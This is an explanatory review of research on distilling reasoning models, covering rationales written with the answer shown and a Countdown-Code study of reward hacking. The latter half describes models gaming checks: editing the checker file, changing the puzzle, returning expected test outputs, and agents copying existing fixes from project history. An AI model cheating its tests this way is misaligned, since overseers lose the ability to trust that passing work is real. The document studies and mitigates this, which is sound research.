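Lee and colleagues measured what this practice costs. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B served as both teacher and student. One prompt gave it only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers sampled two rationales per problem under each prompt, kept the first correct one, and used only the 935 problems with a correct rationale under both. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set with the same recipe. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs:

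| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-shown | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competitions) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competitions) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training on either set of rationales. Training on the rationales it wrote without seeing the answer therefore barely changed its score, while training on those written with the answer shown lowered it substantially. That drop was zero on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the two hardest.

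AIME scores are noisy because each year's contest has only 30 problems. Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the same model's scores can differ by up to 15 points between two random seeds. Here the loss was at least 26.7 points in each of the three runs, which noise is unlikely to explain.

The rationales written with the answer shown were also shorter than those written without it for 732 of the 935 problems, and averaged about 5,800 fewer characters across the whole set. But the student trained on rationales written without the answer and cut to the same length scored 95.0%, so length explains almost none of the loss.

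The damage did not appear on two multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-shown student 40.2%. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of damage to the multiple-choice format, because choosing an option takes little derivation.

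That explanation fits MMLU better than GPQA-Diamond, where many questions take several steps. The untrained model's 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond also looks low. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, measured 46.2% for a Qwen3 model limited to 512 tokens of reasoning and 55.1% with 4,096 tokens. If Lee and colleagues' models wrote little reasoning on these tests, bad reasoning habits had little chance to affect their scores. A multiple-choice format doesn't always protect students, since those that learned to predict dementia from rationales by a teacher that was shown the answer did badly with only two possible outcomes.

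A more serious limitation is the choice of problems. The teacher could solve all 935 without help, whereas researchers usually show the answer only when the teacher fails. Lee and colleagues therefore also followed the STaR recipe, using answer-blind rationales for the problems the teacher solved and answer-shown rationales for the rest. The answer-shown rationales made up 45.8% of the combined data, and adding them lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 95.2% to 91.2%. With a distilled DeepSeek model, the drop was 1.5 points. The damage is much smaller in this realistic case, perhaps because the extra problems also taught the student something, but both models would still have scored higher without them.

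### How early the answer appears

To find what was wrong with the rationales, Lee and colleagues looked at where each one first states the final answer. For a rationale $c$, let $\text{pos}(c)$ be that position as a fraction of its length. The answer-first rate of a set $C$ is the share of rationales that state the answer in their first fifth:

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2]$$

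The rate was 47.4% for the answer-shown rationales and 26.6% for the answer-blind ones. The second rate is well above zero because a model can solve an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of the rationale checking, and an answer such as "2" can also appear early by chance. The gap is wider in the first twentieth of the text, where the answer appears in 41.9% of the answer-shown rationales and 13.3% of the answer-blind ones.

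The answer-shown student picked up the teacher's habit of stating the answer early. Students aren't given the answer at test time, so the rate here counts how often a model states its own eventual answer early. It was 48.7% for the answer-shown student, 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 38.7% for the untrained model. The gap between the two students was still 9.4 points on the 387 problems that all three models solved, so it does not come only from problems the answer-shown student got wrong.

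Part of this gap arises because the answer-shown student writes rationales that are about 29% longer, so a statement at the same distance from the start falls earlier as a fraction of the whole. When Lee and colleagues measured position in characters instead, the gap on problems of matched difficulty shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. The student did pick up the habit, but less strongly than the original rates suggest.

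Oddly, this student writes more than the answer-blind one, even though it trained on shorter rationales, and it often does not finish. In one run it reached no answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. This difference accounts for a little under half of the total loss in accuracy. On the problems both students answered, this student was still 9.5 points less accurate.

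Lee and colleagues attribute both failures to steps missing from the training text. A teacher that knows the answer doesn't need to try an approach, notice that it fails and try another. The student sees only the question, but is trained to reproduce text that depends on the answer. When it has to find an unknown answer, it either argues for an early guess or keeps writing without settling on an answer. In one run, 74.2% of the student's wrong solutions had stated the wrong answer early. This fits the first failure, but early guesses may also be more common on hard problems.

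### What in the text does the damage

Lee and colleagues tested whether stating the answer early harms the student or is a harmless side effect of something else in the rationales. They split the 935 rationales written by a teacher that was shown the answer into 438 that state the answer in the first fifth and 497 that do not, and trained a student on each group. In one run, the student trained on the first group scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the other scored 86.2%.

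The two groups contain different problems, however, and the early group might simply be worse training material. The researchers therefore trained two more students on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems. These scored 94.0% and 94.8%. Subtracting the second difference from the first removes the effect of the problems:

$$(86.2 - 64.2) - (94.8 - 94.0) = 21.2$$

This difference-in-differences averaged 16.9 points over three runs. Discarding the early rationales therefore helps, but it does not fully fix the problem, because the late student was still 8.6 points below its answer-blind control.

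Next they deleted the line where the answer first appears in each of the 438 early rationales. The median cut was 302 characters, about 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited rationales scored 88.8%, which recovers 24.6 of the 29.8 points between the early student and its control. It also beat the student trained on the late rationales. The remaining text still came from a teacher that had been shown the answer, so most of the harm seems to come from stating the answer early.

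The 64.2% starting score was the lowest of three runs; the other two early students scored 71.8% and 66.0%. Against the average of the three, the edit recovers about 21 points instead of 24.6. Deleting a different line of the same length would help show whether the content of the cut mattered or only the interruption.

The last test kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction:

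| Instruction to the teacher | MATH-500 (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution first, and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Neutral ("final-check") | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral ("out-of-band") | 94.3 | 0.7 |

So seeing the answer does little harm unless the prompt also asks the teacher to argue toward it. Lee and colleagues write that the "derive first" instruction restores about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, but the figures in the table work out to about 73%. They recommend it for pipelines that have to show the answer, yet both neutral prompts did better. The neutral students were trained slightly differently. An answer-blind student trained that way scored 96.2% in one run, so the true losses for the neutral prompts may be about a point larger. They would still be smaller than the loss with "derive first".

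### Other teachers and other students

The answer-first rate requires no training to measure. One can generate a small sample of rationales from a candidate teacher with and without the answer, and see how much the rate rises. Lee and colleagues did this for eight models, each of which then trained on its own rationales. The MATH-500 scores are in percent, and DS stands for the students of DeepSeek-R1:

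| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Untrained | Answer-blind | Answer-shown | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DS-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
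| DS-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| DS-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The correlation between the rise and the loss is 0.96 across eight models (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.99). For four of the models, the researchers fixed a prediction before they evaluated the trained students. All four predictions were too low, by 0.2 to 5.4 points. Models with a higher untrained score also tended to lose more, but the correlation was still 0.91 after adjusting for this.

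Six of the eight rows come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. The researchers set aside a ninth model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, because it scored below 5% after training on either kind of rationale, which made the comparison meaningless. Its answer-first rate rose by 45.5 points, the most of any model. A small rise in the answer-first rate does not mean that a model is a good teacher. DS-Llama-8B, in the last row of the table, lost almost nothing from seeing the answers, but it fell by 12 points after training on its own answer-blind rationales.

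In all of these tests the student was a copy of its teacher, but Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on rationales from two unrelated models. The answer-shown student scored 14.8 points below the answer-blind one with NVIDIA's Nemotron as the teacher, and 10.2 points below with GLM-Z1-9B. A smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 6.9 points on average when it trained on Qwen3-8B's rationales, but the three runs varied widely: one lost 16.8 points, one gained 0.2 and one lost 4.0. Its average with answer-blind rationales, 85.7%, was also below its untrained score of 92.6%. The evidence is therefore stronger for transfer to other model families than for transfer to smaller students, which is the more usual case in distillation.

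The effect also appeared in programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution and the filter kept only code that passed the tests. After training on 379 matched problems, the answer-shown student passed 58.8% of the MBPP+ benchmark and the answer-blind student passed 68.3%. A verbatim piece of the reference solution appeared in the first fifth of 13.0% of the answer-shown rationales, compared with 1.3% of the answer-blind ones. Cutting the answer-blind rationales to the same length as the answer-shown ones again made almost no difference.

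### The teacher's shortcut or the prompt's

The student's habit of naming an answer early and then arguing for it is a shortcut. It always works in the training text because the teacher's prompt included the answer. At test time the prompt doesn't include the answer, so the same habit commits the student to a guess.

This is harder to call inheritance, because only the prompt differed and the text Qwen3-8B wrote without seeing the answer was harmless. But the teacher also matters, because the same instruction raised the answer-first rate by more than 26 points in two of the Qwen3 models and not at all in DS-Llama-8B. A student can therefore inherit a teacher's readiness to rationalize, but only if the teacher was asked to rationalize when it wrote the training text.

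Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, reached a similar result with a different kind of training. The student writes the rationale itself and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher, average accuracy over three mathematics competitions was 37.2% before training. Training raised it to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem, and lowered it to 35.0% when the teacher also saw a full solution.

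Gains and losses of 2 points on 90 problems are weak evidence, even with 16 attempts at each, but a related experiment supports them. Five models each learned from a copy of themselves that had seen the solution, and all five got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Scores fell less when the copy had seen only the final answer instead of the whole solution.

Kaur and colleagues trace the problem to words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. The teacher without the solution gave these words more probability than the student did, and the teacher with the solution gave them less. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, also blame the loss of expressed uncertainty. The failures differed even among students whose teachers had no need to search, since rationales became shorter in this kind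 of training but longer in the student that Lee and colleagues trained with a teacher shown the answer.

A teacher that solves more problems when given extra information can still teach worse. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 725 competition problems. It solved 76.4% of them within eight attempts when it saw only the problem, 95.9% with the full solution and 99.4% with a plan of the solution. Students trained by a teacher with either kind of help scored 56% on AIME 2025, compared with 66% before training. The drop is about three questions out of 30, so its size is uncertain. The students' text is more telling, because some of them referred to "the given solution" at test time, when they saw only the question.

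### Using the answer without teaching the habit

If the damage comes from how the teacher writes, a teacher that knows the answer but writes as if it did not should be harmless. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, built such a teacher for Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, first wrote solutions without seeing the answers. A second copy then learned to reproduce the successful rationales when given both the puzzle and its answer. This copy wrote rationales for new puzzles in the same way, and the first model trained on them.

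On puzzles that the first model had rarely or never solved, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 8% to 19%. Rationales written by a teacher that has seen the answer can therefore help, at least when they imitate how the student reasons without seeing it. The gains on grade-school mathematics were smaller. Korman points out that the answer to a Countdown puzzle is an arithmetic expression, which reveals much more of the solution than a single number does.

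Another approach shows the teacher a full human solution instead of only the answer. Mendes and colleagues collected expert solutions to 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Fine-tuning on these solutions directly made the model worse, because experts skip steps that a human reader can fill in. The researchers therefore used a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and had it expand each solution into a rationale about four times as long.

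The expanded rationales had a new fault. When the copy could not justify one of the expert's intermediate results, it often forced the derivation to come out right. Mendes and colleagues call these forced steps rationalization shortcuts, and they tried to train against them with a second frozen copy. It sees only the final answer and a list of numbers from the expert's solution, so it has little choice but to jump from one result to the next. At each token, the student minimizes

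$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_N)$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probabilities, $p_T$ those of the copy with the full solution and $p_N$ those of the copy with only the numbers. The first term pulls the student toward the full solution, and the second pushes it away from the jumps. Minimizing the loss gives

$$p_S \propto \left(\frac{p_T}{p_N^{\,\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

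Suppose the copy with the full solution finds two next tokens equally likely, but the copy with only the numbers gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value the researchers chose, the student should give the first token about 79% of the probability it gives the second. The correction at each token is mild, but it can add up over the hundreds of tokens in a rationale.

On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model solved 63.3% of problems at least once in 128 attempts, up from 51.7% before training, but its success rate on a single attempt fell slightly, from 9.8% to 8.8%. On two harder problem sets, it also solved more problems in 128 attempts, with almost no change on single attempts. Students trained on STaR-style rationalizations of the same problems did worse than the untrained model, so the expert's steps contributed something that the answer alone did not.

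The second copy's contribution is less clear. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard problems, the untrained model solved 41.0% in 128 attempts. Training the student to match the copy with the full solution raised this to 44.0%. Also pushing the student away from the second copy raised it to 46.0%, a gain of only two more problems. Training the student to match the second copy, which had only the numbers, lowered the score to 38.1%, which suggests that this copy's habits are harmful.

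Mendes and colleagues also found that students trained on the expanded rationales with the ordinary next-token loss did better on the training problems and worse on new ones. They take this as a sign that these students had learned the shortcuts. With only 417 problems and five passes through the data, memorization could produce the same pattern. Counting forced steps in the students' own solutions would distinguish the two explanations.

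The method did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker at mathematics. Its loss also requires the probabilities of both frozen copies at every token, so people who have only a teacher's finished text can't use it. For them, *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes having the teacher follow an abstract outline that leaves out the details of the answer. Otherwise they can use Lee and colleagues' simpler measures, which are to generate rationales without showing the teacher the answer where possible, use a neutral prompt where not, and discard rationales that state the answer early.

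## A small share of cheating solutions that passes the correctness filter

A program can pass its tests without doing the task, so a test-based correctness filter may keep some cheating solutions. Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to measure what happens to a student model when a few such solutions pass the filter.

### A puzzle with an editable checker

Countdown-Code presents an arithmetic puzzle as a small programming task. The model gets a few numbers and a target, such as 6, 10, 83 and 96 with a target of 57. It has to combine the numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals the target. One file contains the puzzle and another the program that checks the expression. The model returns both files, so it can change the puzzle or the checker as well as fill in an answer.

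This gives two scores. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned files pass their own check, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A solution that earns only the proxy reward is a cheat, and researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. A computer can compute both scores instantly here, but for ordinary software it may take an expert to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct.

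The filter kept 15,599 of the roughly 16,000 solutions that o4-mini wrote, including about 190 cheats (1.2%). The students trained on all the kept solutions five times. They then went through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earn a reward. This stage used 4,000 new puzzles and the proxy reward, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. The proxy reward failed to catch the same kind of cheats as the filter, so it rewarded them.

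### From near zero to 96%

Khalifa and colleagues first ran the reinforcement learning without any teacher data, on eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle without learning to cheat.

The researchers then fine-tuned those six on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. All six had cheating rates near zero when that training began. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to 80 to 90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B was above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B stayed below 20%.

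It is unclear why some models resisted. The smaller ones cheated less, but they also differed in how they were trained: the researchers updated all of their weights and used LoRA for the larger models. Size also doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B resisted, since it is as large as the models that cheated most. Model families also differed in *Investigating reward hacking*, a project by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. After fine-tuning on some kinds of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models cheated more in new ways whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

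The teacher had cheated only occasionally, as a last resort. Reinforcement learning made cheating the students' usual method, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B solved fewer puzzles honestly as they cheated more.

### How a rare habit takes over

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has the model attempt each puzzle eight times and scores every attempt against the other seven:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

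Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If one attempt cheats and the other seven fail, the cheat scores 2.65 and each failure scores −0.38. If all eight attempts pass honestly, each scores zero and the student learns nothing from that puzzle. Training therefore reinforces a rare cheat most strongly on puzzles that the student cannot solve.

This doesn't explain why students also cheat on puzzles they can solve. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model under that objective is

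$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is 1 for an answer $y$ that passes and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every passing answer gets the same boost, so the proportions among passing answers stay the same. If a student solves a puzzle honestly 50% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, it should end up cheating on that puzzle at most 1/51 of the time, or about 2%.

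Real training differs from this because all problems share one set of weights. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of what the checker accepted. After training with GRPO, that share fell to about 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose to about 79% when all 64 had the same one. In a related test, giving every problem its own copy of the network removed the difference. When the weights are shared, an answer becomes more probable on the other problems each time the checker accepts it on one, and less probable each time the checker rejects it.

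Changing the checker works on every puzzle, so Countdown-Code resembles the case where all problems share a wrong answer. Ordinary weak tests are more like the opposite case, since a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is useless on the next. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models for 400 steps on programming problems with weak tests. The wrong programs that passed did not become more common in any of the three models, and the models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training. In the main experiment, training with far more thorough tests improved scores on new problems by only 0.2 points.

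This contrast would explain why two careful experiments on rewarded errors had such different results, but Li, Pandey and Chen propose it as a hypothesis and have not tested it on either study. The direction of the effect in their own network also depended partly on the learning rate.

### Testing the student too early

A developer who tested these students straight after distillation would have found almost no cheating and might have concluded that the filter had worked. Suppose a student cheats on 0.3% of its attempts. A test on 1,000 puzzles would include three cheats on average, and about one such test in twenty would include none. In 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with 32 puzzles per step and eight attempts at each, the student makes 25,600 attempts. About 77 of them would be cheats even if the rate never rose, and training would reward every one. Khalifa and colleagues' students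 learned to exploit the checker within about 100 steps.

EleutherAI showed how much sampling can miss in a separate experiment. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on cheating solutions and tested the model at intervals. At the first three checkpoints, four kinds of cheating never appeared in 64 attempts at each problem. By the last checkpoint, the model used them in 44% of attempts. The model was still training on cheats, so this experiment does not show the effect of reinforcement learning.

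Measuring a student's starting rate of cheating more precisely would be of limited help in predicting how soon cheating becomes common during reinforcement learning. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and noted when at least half of a model's attempts were cheats. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Models tended to reach it sooner when they made more attempts per problem. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning would therefore learn more from a few trial runs, scored on whether the model really does the task, than from a longer test of the distilled student.

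### How many cheats it takes

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the more resistant small models just needed a higher share of cheating solutions. They removed honest solutions from the filtered data until cheating solutions made up 5, 10 or 20% of what was left. Even at 5%, the students reliably learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

Removing honest solutions raises the share of cheating solutions without adding any, so the share seems to matter more than the number. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of dataset size. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their own, much smaller models need a higher concentration.

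Another possible reason is that the students had fewer honest solutions to learn from. If this made them worse at the puzzle, they would have earned fewer rewards for honest solutions, and cheating would have accounted for a larger share of their rewards.

### The teacher's way of cheating

A model can cheat in Countdown-Code in two broad ways, by making the checker accept anything or by changing the puzzle into one it has already solved. o4-mini tampered with the checker, and so did the students trained on its solutions. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the numbers or the target instead.

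This suggests that the students copied a particular method and did not just become more willing to cheat. However, the paper's examples come from different models, Qwen2.5-7B with the teacher's solutions and Qwen2.5-3B without them. The evidence would be stronger if a single model switched methods after training on the teacher's solutions.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind from a real coding agent. It compares SWE-agent-LM-32B with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and finds that the student uses the teacher's full range of actions. This evidence is weaker because two models with the same tools might overlap this much without any copying.

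The cheating also spread to tasks outside the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues gave the students problems from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged which solutions exploited the visible tests, for instance by returning the expected outputs without computing them. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. On harder problems from LeetCode, the share reached 14%. These figures are approximate because the judge's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

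Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the students had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward, since returning expected outputs is a different trick from changing the checker. But the HumanEval prompt was very similar to the puzzle prompt. Both gave the model two files to edit and promised a reward only if the test passed, so the students may have learned to cheat only in tasks that look like these.

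### Remedies, and a better control

The researchers tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the most susceptible student:

| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction not to change the checker | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction not to change the checker | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none at test time | Fell early, then partly recovered |
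| Smaller reward for cheats | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Cheats removed before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78% |

In inoculation prompting, the prompt includes permission to exploit the loophole during reinforcement learning but not at test time. The model cheated on nearly every puzzle with this permission and almost never without it.

The smaller reward for a cheat that passed was 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. Even 0.25 is more than a failed attempt earns, but GRPO compares attempts at the same puzzle, so a cheat can score below average once some of the other attempts are honest solutions. Larger penalties worked better, and they also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15% and on LeetCode from 14% to 3%. Applying them requires only a program that detects changes to the files, while removing the cheats in advance requires a reliable check of every solution,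 but only once.

The last row of the table is also the best evidence that the student inherited the cheating. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the teacher data without the 190 cheats, it hardly cheated at all after the same reinforcement learning. The six models without teacher data are a poor control because they also lacked the 15,000 honest solutions, o4-mini's style of reasoning and the required file format, any of which might have made later cheating easier. With only the cheats removed, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, so most of the cheating in the 96% case must have replaced solutions that the student could have learned to find.

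For this purpose, the cleaned data from the same teacher is nearly equivalent to data from a second teacher that never cheats. The two datasets would differ slightly because the removed examples were puzzles that o4-mini had failed to solve. Replacing them with honest solutions to the same puzzles would have kept the difficulty equal. The larger limitation is that Khalifa and colleagues ran this control on only one model. For Qwen3-8B and the others, the case for inheritance still depends on the comparison with untreated models. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat without a teacher.

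### Cheats in real training data

A contamination rate of 1.2% is not unusually high. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined solutions that had passed their tests and gone into public training sets for coding agents. Language-model reviewers judged 6.9% of sampled solutions to be wrong in SWE-smith (the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B), 5.4% in R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym samples left out solutions identical to the reference fix, so their rates slightly overstate those of the full sets.

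Most of these errors may not be cheats in the sense of Countdown-Code. Some are incomplete repairs that the tests happened to accept, and if Li, Pandey and Chen are right, reinforcement learning would not necessarily amplify them. Others are closer to the cheating in Countdown-Code, such as a patch that recognizes the exact case in the test and treats it specially. This strategy could work on many tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that software agents in training cheated by retrieving existing fixes from a project's history or copying finished code from elsewhere in the environment, which could also work on many tasks.

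Countdown-Code is simpler than these settings because the model finishes in a single turn, its cheating is easy to see, and it has permission to edit the file that grades it. Blocking access to that file would have prevented this particular trick, but not the special-casing that Rajan found.

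## Fixing the sequence of step types before the rationale is written

Bad rationales can be made harder to write by requiring a certain form, rather than discarded afterwards. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Their teacher model is given the question and the answer, but before it explains anything, it has to write a skeleton that lists the type of each step without the results.

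The study used open-ended requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max wrote a reference answer to each of 10,000 requests over several rounds of drafting and merging. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote rationales for these answers under different instructions. Each answer is a whole reply rather than a number or a letter, which affects how to read the scores.

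### Three measures of dependence on the answer

The simplest measure is word overlap, which the paper calls lexical anchoring:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, A)}{|A|}$$

$\text{LCS}(R, A)$ is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in the rationale $R$ and the answer $A$, with gaps allowed, and $|A|$ is the answer's length. In the published version of the paper, the score excludes words that also appear in the question. A teacher can lower this score just by paraphrasing.

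Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer steered the writing. A scoring model reads the rationale twice, once with the answer in view and once without, and predicts each next token:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

$Q$ is the question, $R_{<t}$ is the rationale up to token $t$, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token is certain. Suppose two candidates for the next token are equally likely without the answer but have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with it. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so this position contributes 0.37. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the drop at only five points in each rationale.

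Probabilistic anchoring measures how well one can recover the answer from the rationale:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and negative scores count as zero. Suppose those tokens have a typical probability of 1/16 given the question alone and 1/8 given both the question and the rationale. The base-2 logarithms are then −4 and −3, and the score is 0.25.

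Penalizing a high score can make sense here, even though good rationales also make their answers more predictable, because an open-ended request has many good replies. Rationales that the model wrote without seeing the reference reply removed only 0.3% of the uncertainty about it. A rationale that removes much more probably contains details of one particular reply. This reasoning does not apply to questions with a single right answer, such as the carpet problem.

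### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the teacher not to reveal what it knows. Peng and colleagues' neutral prompt asks for a solution and then an explanation of it. Their suppression prompt adds, three times over, that the explanation must not state or hint at anything in the solution. A stronger version threatens the model with severe punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, multiplied by 100:

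| Instruction to the teacher | Word overlap | Steering by the answer | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.0 | 31.5 | 5.8 |
| Hide the answer | 12.8 (average of both hiding prompts) | 34.7 | 5.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 12.8 (average of both hiding prompts) | 34.7 | 5.5 |
| Skeleton first | 11.4 | 22.8 | 4.6 |
| Answer not shown | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Hiding the answer reduced word overlap but increased steering by about 3 points, so the rationales depended on the answer slightly more even though they looked more independent of it. Peng and colleagues explain this with psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory. People who try not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which keeps the bear in mind. A model that must avoid the answer might likewise have to compare each token with it.

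Other experiments support only part of this. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in a model's internal activity. The classifiers detected a forbidden concept more easily than one the prompt never mentioned. But in some measurements the forbidden concept faded in the model's deeper layers, while an openly mentioned concept stayed strong. On average the model also attended less to the forbidden concept than to an openly mentioned one, though a few attention heads (small components that pick out relevant words) did the opposite. Open mention is the fairer comparison for the neutral prompt, since the teacher is given the answer under both prompts. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) did find a rebound after instructions not to mention something, and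 the rebound grew when longer or related text followed the instruction.

A simpler explanation is that a teacher that avoids stating the answer still chooses its words with the answer in mind, so a reader who has seen the answer can predict them better. Steering would then rise even if the model did no internal monitoring. Peng and colleagues call their own account a hypothesis and propose tests, such as checking whether the model attends more to an answer it has to hide, but they leave those tests for later.

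The effect is also smaller than first reported. In a February 2026 preprint, hiding the answer raised recoverability from 37.0 to 44.4 on an earlier version of the scale, but in the published version recoverability falls slightly. The preprint also used a different middle measure, based on how evenly uncertainty was spread over a rationale, which the researchers dropped because it depended heavily on length. On the larger Qwen3-8B, steering increased by only about 1 point on a range rescaled to 0 to 100, compared with about 5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. There is therefore fairly good evidence that hiding the answer doesn't reduce steering, but only weak evidence that it increases steering.

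This does not contradict Lee and colleagues, whose "derive first" instruction recovered much of the lost accuracy in mathematics. Their teacher could still state the answer at the end, whereas the suppression prompt forbids even a hint of it anywhere in the explanation, even though the explanation is supposed to lead to that answer.

### Writing the skeleton first

The skeleton prompt gives the teacher eight step types: plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarize, backtrack, reflect and branch (compare several approaches). Each step has one of these types and a short summary of what to do. The summary may say "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". For the carpet problem, a skeleton could look like this:

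1. Plan: identify the quantity that the question asks for.
2. Retrieve: recall how to find the area of a rectangle.
3. Infer: calculate the area of the floor.
4. Infer: subtract the carpet the owner already has.
5. Evaluate: check that both areas are in the same unit.
6. Summarize: state how much more carpet the owner needs.

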